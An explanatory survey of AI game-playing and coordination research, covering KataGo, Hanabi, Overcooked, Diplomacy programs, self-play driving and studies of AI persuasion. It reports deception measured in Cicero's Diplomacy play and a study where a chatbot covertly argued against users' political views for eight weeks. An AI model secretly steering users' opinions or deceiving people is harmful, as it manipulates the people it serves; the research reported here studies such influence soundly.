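Perfect play does follow a pattern, however. Each position has a *Grundy number*, the smallest whole number (including 0) that isn't the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move. If a position's number is 0, the player to move loses against perfect play, because every move leads to a nonzero position and the opponent can always return to 0. A perfect player who is winning therefore always moves to a position whose Grundy number is 0.

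AlphaZero played Chomp and Connect Four strongly but couldn't sustain that level. In Chomp it didn't consistently return to 0, and in Connect Four it strayed from the perfect line. Giving the Chomp network several past positions as well as the current one didn't solve the problem on rectangular boards.

Kong and colleagues then added an *oracle*, a source of perfect moves, and trained the network to predict those moves as well as its usual targets. The program now played whole games perfectly on a 10-by-11 Chomp board and came close on a 9-by-10 board. In Connect Four, it made its first mistake later than before but still didn't play perfectly. So at least on the larger Chomp board, the network could learn perfect play but had lacked the right training signal.

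A likely reason is that self-play rewards a move that leads to a win, even if better play by the opponent would have prevented it. If a program makes a mistake that gives up a won position and its copy fails to take advantage, the result still counts in favour of the mistake. This resembles the blind spot in Go, though in these games the missed moves may just be hard to find. An oracle removes the difficulty, but people can build one only for games small enough to solve.

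### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, starting each game with a two-stone handicap. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers used the handicap to give both sides roughly equal chances, because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

Shin also had much more time than KataGo. He had five hours per game, followed by 30-second overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. In a game of 245 moves, KataGo's 20 seconds per move add up to about 40 minutes.

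*이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves. He won the second by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. In the third, he avoided complicated fights, protected his lead and won by 11.5 points, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Observers had mostly expected him to lose the match because KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at the same handicap.

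PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves the handicap out of its headline and says that Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo on July 21, although he had already beaten it two days earlier and Pelrine had used the cyclic attack to win games without a handicap in 2023. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more carefully calls the second game the first official win by a professional and says that Shin received two handicap stones.

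Three games are too few to establish that two stones is the right handicap. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two of the three 22% of the time. The time limits also make it harder to estimate the gap if both sides had the same time.

The scores suggest that KataGo would win an even game. Two stones gave Shin a lead of about 17 to 18.5 points at the start. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo gained roughly 13 points on him in the second and 6 in the third. With the same play and no handicap, Shin would have lost both. These figures may exaggerate the gap, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points to stay safe, but Shin also had far more time than KataGo, which may have narrowed it. The match is good evidence that the best human is within about two stones of KataGo under these time limits, but it gives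 no reason to expect him to win an even game by ordinary play.

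## Games with partners and negotiation

A partner, unlike an opponent, has to understand a program's moves. A program that practises only with copies of itself can learn to play very well with them but poorly with anyone else. Human data is therefore useful in cooperative games in a way it isn't in chess or Go, because it shows what other players will expect. Researchers have also tried to prepare programs for human partners without human data, with mixed success.

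### Why the zero-sum guarantee fails

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a program at least a certain average result against any opponent, including one who makes mistakes. It doesn't matter which equilibrium the program finds, because the guarantee holds even if the opponent has learned a different one.

When players share a reward, one player's mistake hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games in which a program moves and a person replies. In the competitive game, the program picks an option worth 3 points to it if the person replies correctly, and the person's mistake raises that to 7. In the cooperative game, it picks an option worth 8 if the person replies correctly, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result available.

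How well a program plays with a partner also depends on which equilibrium it finds. Suppose two people meet in a corridor, and each steps to their own left or right. If they choose the same side, they pass and score 1. Otherwise they collide and score 0. Let p be a self-play program's probability of stepping right. With a copy of itself, stepping right scores p on average and stepping left scores 1 − p, so training pushes p up to 1 if it starts above a half and down to 0 if it starts below. About half of training runs produce a program that always goes right, and the rest produce one that always goes left. Each program scores 1 with its own copy, but two programs from separate runs score 0.5 on average, the same as two players choosing at random.

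Suppose people already go right by convention. A program that learned to go left scores 0 with all of them. More self-play can't correct this, because switching sides would lower its score with its copy from 1 to 0. A little human data would reveal the convention. If people in the records step right 90% of the time, the best reply is to always step right, which scores 0.9 on average.

Real games have many such conventions. With ten independent ones like this, two separately trained programs would agree on all ten in about one pairing in a thousand. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) call language the clearest case. A program that learned to communicate only by self-play would almost certainly not learn English, however much computing power it had. They also note that self-play has worked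 well in six-player poker, which also has no such guarantee but gives players little reason to cooperate.

### Other-Play

One remedy is to stop a program from learning arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with a copy of itself, but two separately trained programs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. With a stranger, the 0.9 lever is the sensible choice because it is the only one that stands out.

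Other-Play finds this lever by shuffling labels during training. The program maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling of things that could swap places without changing the game. The nine 1-point levers are interchangeable, so a program that always pulls the third lever will find its relabelled copy pulling the same one only a ninth of the time. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so relabelling leaves it alone.

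Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play to Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards. The players work together to build five coloured stacks in order, for up to 25 points. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. The researchers trained 12 networks with each method and paired them up.

| Training | Score with itself | Score with separately trained versions |
|---|---|---|
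| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All of these | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one mismatched pair, a self-play program hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. Both programs played the same 20 decks, and the Other-Play team scored higher on 15 of them and tied on two, although its program had trained without any human games. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 points with versions of itself from other training runs, so a program's score with other programs is a poor guide to its score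 with people.

Other-Play can't identify which convention people have already settled on. In the corridor, left and right are interchangeable, so after relabelling, every policy scores 0.5. The program needs an instruction or examples to determine which side people use.

### Human models and varied partners in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook three onions in a pot and serve the soup for a shared reward. They recorded 12 to 17 games of people playing together in each of five kitchens and trained imitation models on them. They then used reinforcement learning to train a program with an imitation model as its partner, so the human data shaped how the partner played and the program could learn whatever worked best with it.

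Sixty people each played a cooking game with one type of program as their partner. The program trained with a model of a human player scored higher than self-play programs in three kitchens and about the same in the other two. In some kitchens, it and its human partner also outscored pairs of people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play programs acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play program waited by one pot while its partner was filling the other.

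These programs did even worse with a simulated human than with real ones, probably because real people worked out the programs' habits and adjusted. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the imitation model helped because its erratic play exposed the program to more situations, rather than because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got good results from variety alone. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

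1. Train 32 programs separately by self-play, so that they develop different conventions.
2. Save each one at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from hopeless to expert.
3. Freeze these partners and train a new program to score well with all of them.

In a study with 114 people, this program scored higher on average than both a self-play program and one trained with a human model, and people preferred playing with it. When the researchers left the weak partners out of training, the number of soups delivered with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7.

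The agent trained on human data was a fairly weak rival, though. It had practised with a single imitation model, trained on half of 25 recorded games. The study shows that practising with varied artificial partners can work better than practising with one crude imitation of a person. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two.

A varied set of score-maximising partners also leaves out people who want something other than the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play program still added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless.

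In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a program that had practised with a deliberately varied set of conventions did better in a small, ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner, whose teams averaged 3.25. This suggests that a program can be a better partner than a skilled person, at least in that setting, but the study had only 25 participants and the result was barely significant (p = 0.045).

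### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if a program had to cook in many different kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a generator that can produce about 10^17 kitchens. Their program played only with itself and never trained in the five standard kitchens.

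They first tested the idea on a game much like the corridor. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach different green squares. Ordinary self-play produces a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the reverse. When the squares and starting positions change every game, no such rule works, and the program has to respond to where its partner is going. Programs trained separately this way scored 0.931 when paired on a layout they had never seen. Perfect coordination would score 0.955.

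In Overcooked, 80 people played in one of two standard kitchens. The program trained across kitchens scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's moves and learns to predict them. Both of those methods had trained in the kitchens used for the test. But people rated the cross-kitchen program as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it learned a general habit of keeping out of the way, which people liked even when it lowered the score.

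Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero on 100 new Overcooked kitchens, so self-play across kitchens is much better than its reputation in cooperative games suggests. But a partner's intentions are mostly visible in Overcooked, and getting out of someone's way works under almost any convention. Hanabi players rely much more on hints with agreed meanings.

### Hanabi with human-like partners

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up a standard test for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. Testing with people is slow and expensive, so they built stand-ins for human players from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, whose players use a shared set of strategies called the H-Group conventions.

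Models trained only by imitation were poor stand-ins for human players. In Hanabi, three mistakes end the game, and under the challenge's rules the team then scores zero. Pairs of imitation models failed this way in 11% to 18% of games, and teams of three in 66% to 76%. The researchers therefore continued training by self-play, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. This cut the failure rate to under 0.4%, but it also lowered accuracy at matching human moves by 3 to 8 percentage points in the cases where the researchers reported the change.

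Other researchers can use only 3,079 of the human games and must submit their programs to play with the hidden stand-ins. The first results are below.

| Method | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | – |
| Training with an imitation model as partner | Public games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
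| Imitation, then self-play with a KL penalty | Public games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model | Conventions described in the prompt | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None specific to Hanabi | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation | Public games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Training with an imitation model as partner | Full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |

The best two-player entry that followed the data limit, off-belief learning, used no human games. It first treats a hint only as a literal statement about the cards, then adds further meanings in a fixed order, so separate training runs tend to arrive at the same conventions. These conventions seem close enough to human ones for the method to do well.

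However, when the same method of training with an imitation model used the full collection, its score rose from 19.41 to 22.59 and overtook off-belief learning, so human data does help when there is enough of it. The comparison somewhat favors this method, because the stand-ins learned from the same collection. DeepSeek-R1 had no training in Hanabi and played only 100 games instead of 1,000, but describing the human conventions to it nearly doubled its two-player score. A written explanation can therefore partly replace thousands of example games for a language model.

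*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired people with programs built on human data, and the people didn't know which of their partners were programs. Across players of mixed ability, two such programs were better partners than human experts with more than 500 hours of experience. But experts did better with other experts than with the programs. The groups were small, so this difference is uncertain, but it makes sense if experts share refined conventions that the programs had only partly learned.

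### DORA: Diplomacy from scratch

The seven players in Diplomacy fight over 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. If the game ends in a draw, a player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The total is fixed, but two players can both gain at the expense of a third. To do so, they have to coordinate, because a unit usually needs support from another to win a fight, and the supporting order has to name exactly the move the other player makes.

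Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy without messages, using no human games. A player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders, so DORA's policy network proposes a small number for each player. DORA then changes a few orders at a time for neighbouring units and keeps any change that improves the result. It computes an approximate equilibrium among these candidates, looking one turn ahead, and trains its policy and value networks on the output of that calculation. The method is much like AlphaZero with an equilibrium calculation in place of MCTS.

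DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Top players could practise against it first, but it won all 13 of its games against them as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. However, a program trained to exploit DORA beat it in about 90% of games.

In the seven-player game, an average player scores 14.3%. The table shows how one program scored against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that searches using networks trained on human games. The human-started version used the same kind of training as DORA but started with networks like these.

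| One player | Six others | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started version | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started version | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average when it played among SearchBots, but SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. The two DORAs, which differed only in random seed, also did badly with each other. As in the corridor problem, but on a much larger scale, each group had its own way of cooperating that an outsider couldn't join. Training that started from human games produced a group with habits much closer to SearchBot's.

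### Diplodocus: self-play held near human play

Self-play can drift away from human games even when training starts from them. Diplodocus, the program in Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 paper, kept DORA's training loop but replaced its equilibrium calculation with a version of piKL, the search method with a KL penalty for departing from human play. The human reference policy stayed fixed throughout training.

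People differ in how closely they stick to common habits, so Bakhtin and colleagues gave the simulated players different penalties for departing from those habits. The strength of each player's penalty, λ, varies between 0.0001 and 0.1 during a game. Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of these types, which makes their predicted behaviour roughly human. After the opening turn, it chooses its own orders with the weakest penalty so that it can exploit that behaviour.

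In tests among a varied group of programs, two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%. A program that started from human games but was free to move away from human play scored 15%, hardly better than DORA's 13%. Another that kept proposing human-like orders during training scored 20%.

The team then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program.

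| Player | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Best-ranked human | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Each program played 50 games, and the ranking used an Elo system that accounted for the strength of opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The results do show that it is far better than DORA, which was about average among the participants.

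Like the cooks trained by Carroll and colleagues, BRBot learned by playing with imitation models of people. Its 23% score suggests that most of the improvement over DORA came from having any reasonable model of the other players. Diplodocus's more careful model may have helped further, but the tournament was too small to tell.

Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which program had played. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They thought DORA started unnecessary fights and didn't foresee that people would hold a grudge. BRBot offered help to everyone, and one expert pointed out that this was equivalent to offering it to no one. One expert called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak, although they had seen different games.

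### Cicero: did it win by talking?

Meta's Cicero, released in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players exchange private messages before giving their orders. It first plans a set of moves, and a language model then writes messages that fit the plan. Cicero needed human data because a program can't learn English by playing against itself. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

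That result doesn't show whether Cicero negotiated well or simply played well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* by having seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games. In each game, four copies were silent and three could send one kind of message: normal English, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games.

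The kind of message made almost no difference. The best kind added 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. But seven copies of one program already share the same habits, so they may have little need to communicate. Messages could matter more with human players, who are much harder to predict.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. To measure persuasion, they asked players to enter their planned orders before talking. If England suggested a move that Germany hadn't planned, and Germany then made it, that counted as persuasion. A player who agreed to a move but didn't make it had broken a commitment. The players also marked which messages they thought were lies.

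Cicero won nearly every game, including games against top players. Yet it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players, and they could reliably tell it was a program. Its messages were mostly about immediate deals, while the best human players build alliances.

This is good evidence that Cicero's strength came mainly from strategy, but it doesn't show that its messages were useless. A player who never answers might find no allies, so Cicero may have needed to converse competently even if doing so gave it no edge over people who also talk. A more direct test would have people play against both a silent and a talking Cicero.

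### General language models at Diplomacy

More recent work tests language models not trained specifically for Diplomacy. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) had models including GPT-4o and o1 play with and without a negotiation phase, in games with two to five players. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested 16 models on the full game. Selected models each played France 20 times against the same opponents, and their scores combined how long they survived, how many centres they held and how early they won. Even a model with 24 billion parameters could finish games and win, for about $1 per game.

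These scores rank the models against each other but can't be compared with Cicero's results in a league of human players. As with Cicero, a good final score may also have little to do with negotiation. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier work and instead uses a language model to label the tactics in each message, then compares them with human tactics and examines which are associated with success.

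Unlike DORA, a language model starts out knowing English and what people generally expect of an ally, because it has read an enormous amount of human writing. But it lacks DORA's practice at working out the consequences of orders.

### Driving without human data

Self-play has produced a robust general-purpose driver without any human driving data, although drivers' dependence on shared conventions suggests it should fail. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained this driving policy, called Gigaflow, in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. It covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026).

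Part of the explanation may be that the simulator and the rewards already contain many of the conventions. If each player in the corridor game gets an extra 0.1 for stepping right, then from an even start stepping right is worth 0.6 and stepping left 0.5, so every training run should end up going right. A reward for staying aligned with the lane favors one convention in driving in the same way. People chose which way the lanes run, and the program learns their choice from the map instead of from other drivers.

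Gigaflow also practised with varied partners. Its training weighted the rewards differently for each driver, so comfort might count more for some and speed for others. This resembles Fictitious Co-Play, except that the drivers differ in their rewards as well as their behaviour. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* credits this variation with much of Gigaflow's success. Without it, programs trained for 10^11 steps still had trouble in traffic controlled by a simple rule-based model instead of their own policy, and longer training didn't close the gap.

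It also helps that drivers can see each other and adjust continuously, whereas Diplomacy players reveal their orders all at once. Slowing down when another car behaves oddly is safe under most conventions, while in Hanabi there may be no cautious response to a hint that a player has misread.

Self-play drivers can fail to learn a convention if neither the rewards nor the physics lead them to it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on policies trained with Gigaflow's ideas on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They nearly always turned from the correct lane and got through intersections without colliding, but they ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. A stop sign has no physical effect on a car, so if a program's copies all ignore it and avoid each other some other way, self-play doesn't correct them. These policies did worse than Gigaflow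 on standard tests, so some of their faults may come from less training.

Researchers disagree about whether to add human data to self-play. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that self-play drivers can behave unpredictably around people, and rewards them for staying close to a model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that penalizing departures from human driving keeps self-play from exploring beyond what the recorded drivers did. *SHRED* (2026) also uses no human examples, but gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different goals, rewards and ways of moving, whereas Gigaflow used the same kind of motion for all of them.

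Most of this evidence comes from simulation. Unlike the Hanabi and Diplomacy programs, these drivers have not been tested with large numbers of real people who react to their actions.

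## Is competition needed to exceed human social and strategic skill?

Whether a program needs competition to exceed people depends on the skill and on what counts as competition. Programs that play with partners have gained more from learning how people behave than from beating copies of themselves. But self-play, the method behind the strongest Go and chess programs, is a form of competition, and some researchers expect it to improve social skills too.

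### What counts as competition

People use the word for three different things:

- An *adapting opponent* changes during training as the program does. AlphaGo Zero's opponent was always a recent copy of itself.
- A *win-or-lose objective* rewards the program for beating someone, even if that opponent never changes.
- *Recorded competition* is the effort people made to beat each other when they produced the training data.

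A program can have an adapting opponent, a win-or-lose objective, or human game records without having all three. AlphaGo Zero had the first two but no human records. Before its self-play training, CrazyAra had human games and their results but no opponent that learned alongside it, and it still won a short match against a world champion.

A problem with a checkable answer involves none of the three. For example, a program that searches for a proof either finds one or doesn't, and no opponent loses if it succeeds.

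*Strategic skill* means winning under fixed rules. *Social skill* here means predicting, persuading and cooperating with people. An agent can surpass people at one without surpassing them at the other. For example, Cicero won nearly all its Diplomacy games against people but was less persuasive than they were.

### The case for competition

The argument that social skill requires competition has three premises:

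1. Imitation can't take a program past the people it copies.
2. Getting past them requires a signal that doesn't come from their judgement.
3. In social matters, only a rival can supply that signal.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known defence of premises 1 and 2. David Silver led AlphaGo's development, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026), Silver has argued that reinforcement learning is the only way to create AI that surpasses human knowledge.

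Silver and Sutton say that copying people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they think imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the human record. This claim is narrower than premise 1 and easier to defend. An imitator can beat every player it copied by pooling their skill, but nobody has shown that pooling can produce something like AlphaGo's move 37.

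Premise 1 also fails for one social skill, predicting what people will do. A model that imitates people is trained to predict them, so human skill at prediction doesn't limit it. Maia's accuracy is limited by how consistently people play, not by how well a person could guess their moves.

For premise 2, Silver and Sutton argue that if a person rates a program's actions before seeing their consequences, the program can't learn a strategy that the rater underestimates, so human judgement becomes "an impenetrable ceiling". They propose *grounded rewards* instead, which measure an action's consequences. For a baking assistant, a rating from someone who has eaten the cake is a better reward than one from an expert who has only read the recipe. They add that the data has to keep improving as the program does, because a strong program soon outgrows any fixed method of generating examples.

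Premise 2 is mostly right that large improvements need a signal from outside human judgement, but that signal doesn't have to come from self-play. It can be as simple as the rules of a game. CrazyAra's search used the rules to work out where each move led, without any new games to learn from.

Silver and Sutton don't argue for premise 3, and their examples count against it. They say grounded rewards can come from people in the program's surroundings, such as a user who reports feeling tired after exercise, and that user isn't competing with the program. A program could similarly learn persuasion from whether listeners change their minds, and cooperation from how well a shared task goes.

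*One Model, All Roles* (2026) comes closest to applying the full argument to social skill. It describes a language model that learns by playing every part in a conversation, and reports that skills such as persuasion emerge without direct supervision. When the roles had competing goals, the model also became more collaborative. However, some of the improvement was on measures used as training rewards, and the rest was on ratings from 0 to 10, which don't show whether the model would persuade a person.

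*IB-RL* (2026) makes a more limited case by studying how a simulated practice partner should change during training. Most earlier programs for negotiation, persuasion and sales learned from fixed data or a fixed simulated customer. Even if a changing partner helps, it doesn't have to be a rival.

### Ways past human level without a rival

Programs have surpassed the people they learned from through both pooling and search, and a checkable outcome can take them much further. Silver and Sutton themselves cite AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a computer proof checker. The checker supplied unlimited reliable rewards, though it was not an opponent and did not improve.

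In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified a computer-checked proof of the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. A superhuman result therefore doesn't require an opponent at the task, though the proof doesn't show how Anthropic trained Claude.

A good move in a game, unlike a step in a proof, has to work against someone who is trying to stop it. A program therefore has to face strong opposition, either in training or in the replies its search considers. This is a good reason to expect strategic skill to depend on opposition, even if the opponent is only simulated.

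Much of social skill does not require competition. A partner wants the program to succeed, and a listener may be open to persuasion. Negotiation and deception are closer to chess, because the other side has a reason to resist.

### Persuading better than debate champions

The best direct evidence on social skill comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 members of the public.

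In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
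|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

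Forty-three debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's. The rise was too small to be statistically significant, so a short period of practice against a stronger opponent did not clearly help them.

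Hackenburg and colleagues used general models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without training them further, and prompted them to persuade by providing information. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had compared eight persuasion strategies. The models therefore beat champions without being specially trained against rival persuaders in the experiment.

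Competition may still have contributed. We can't tell from the experiments what the developers' own training added, and human writing is full of arguments that people made to win. Learning from those arguments may be part of the reason the models argue well.

### How much of the lead was speed

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and message length, the measured difference between it and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of under two points.

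Speed mattered because it let the AI make more checkable factual claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive a group was, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

This result makes the AI's lead weaker evidence of insight into people. The lead still counts as superhuman performance, since chess programs also owe much of their strength to speed. But at human speed, the models were only as persuasive as very good human debaters, roughly what one might hope for from a system that has learned from a great deal of human argument. The experiments give no sign that the models had discovered a method of persuasion that people don't know.

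In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The AI's lead of nearly 15 pence is clear, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

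All the conversations were between strangers and in writing, a medium that favors fast writers. People might do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

### From one conversation to lasting influence

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

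Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more realistic kind of influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another was an ordinary chatbot, and some of its users also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

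Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger of chatbots, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

The covert chatbot's failure doesn't show that AI is worse than people at covert persuasion, since the experiment included no human persuaders. The two studies are compatible because a program can be more persuasive than a champion in conversation and still have little influence if such conversations seldom happen.

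Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that these results haven't carried over to the real world at all. He points out that political campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere can use the same models, so the effects should be visible by now. This argument is a reasonable challenge to claims about superhuman influence, though successful covert campaigns would be hard to see.

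### What self-play adds to language models in games

Several groups have trained language models by self-play in games and compared the results with imitation. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) used six games, including Connect Four and a simple form of poker. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used noughts and crosses, the same poker game and a negotiation game, then tested the models on eight sets of reasoning problems unrelated to the games. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used games in which players talk, accuse each other and vote.

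| Study | Measure | What the imitator copied | Untrained | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Games won | The model's own wins | 32.2% | 43.5% | 50.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Reasoning problems solved | Games by a larger model | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| He and colleagues | Games won | Wins by stronger models | 33.3% | 56.7% | 68.6% |

Self-play beat imitation in all three studies, but each time the gain was smaller than imitation's gain over the untrained model. None of the imitation models learned from human games, so the table doesn't show what self-play adds to imitation of good human game data. The self-play model in the last row also started from the imitation model.

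Zhang and colleagues had their model play 1,000 games in each setting, against a random player, a copy of itself or a search program at one of six strengths. They rated each move by how often the model won after playing it in that position. They then trained the model to copy moves that won more than half the time, and trained it further to prefer those moves to the others.

A copy of the model was the most useful opponent. The untrained model beat the random player 57% of the time and the strongest search program only 5%, so games against either gave it less variety and fewer instructive contrasts between good and bad moves. The copy stayed fixed in that first round, so its advantage came from being equally skilled rather than from adapting. Further rounds against earlier versions helped at first, but by the third the model had become slightly worse.

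The new skill transferred only weakly. On three unfamiliar games against a random player, the model's average rose from 65% to 73%, mostly because its result in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 37% to 60%. A prisoner who always betrays the other can never do worse than the other, so the model may simply have become more willing to betray. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

Liu and colleagues found wider transfer. In their method, one model plays both sides, and training makes each response more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The method first subtracts the average result for that game and role from each result, since moving first may be an advantage. Without this correction, the model eventually stopped writing out its reasoning and just gave a move.

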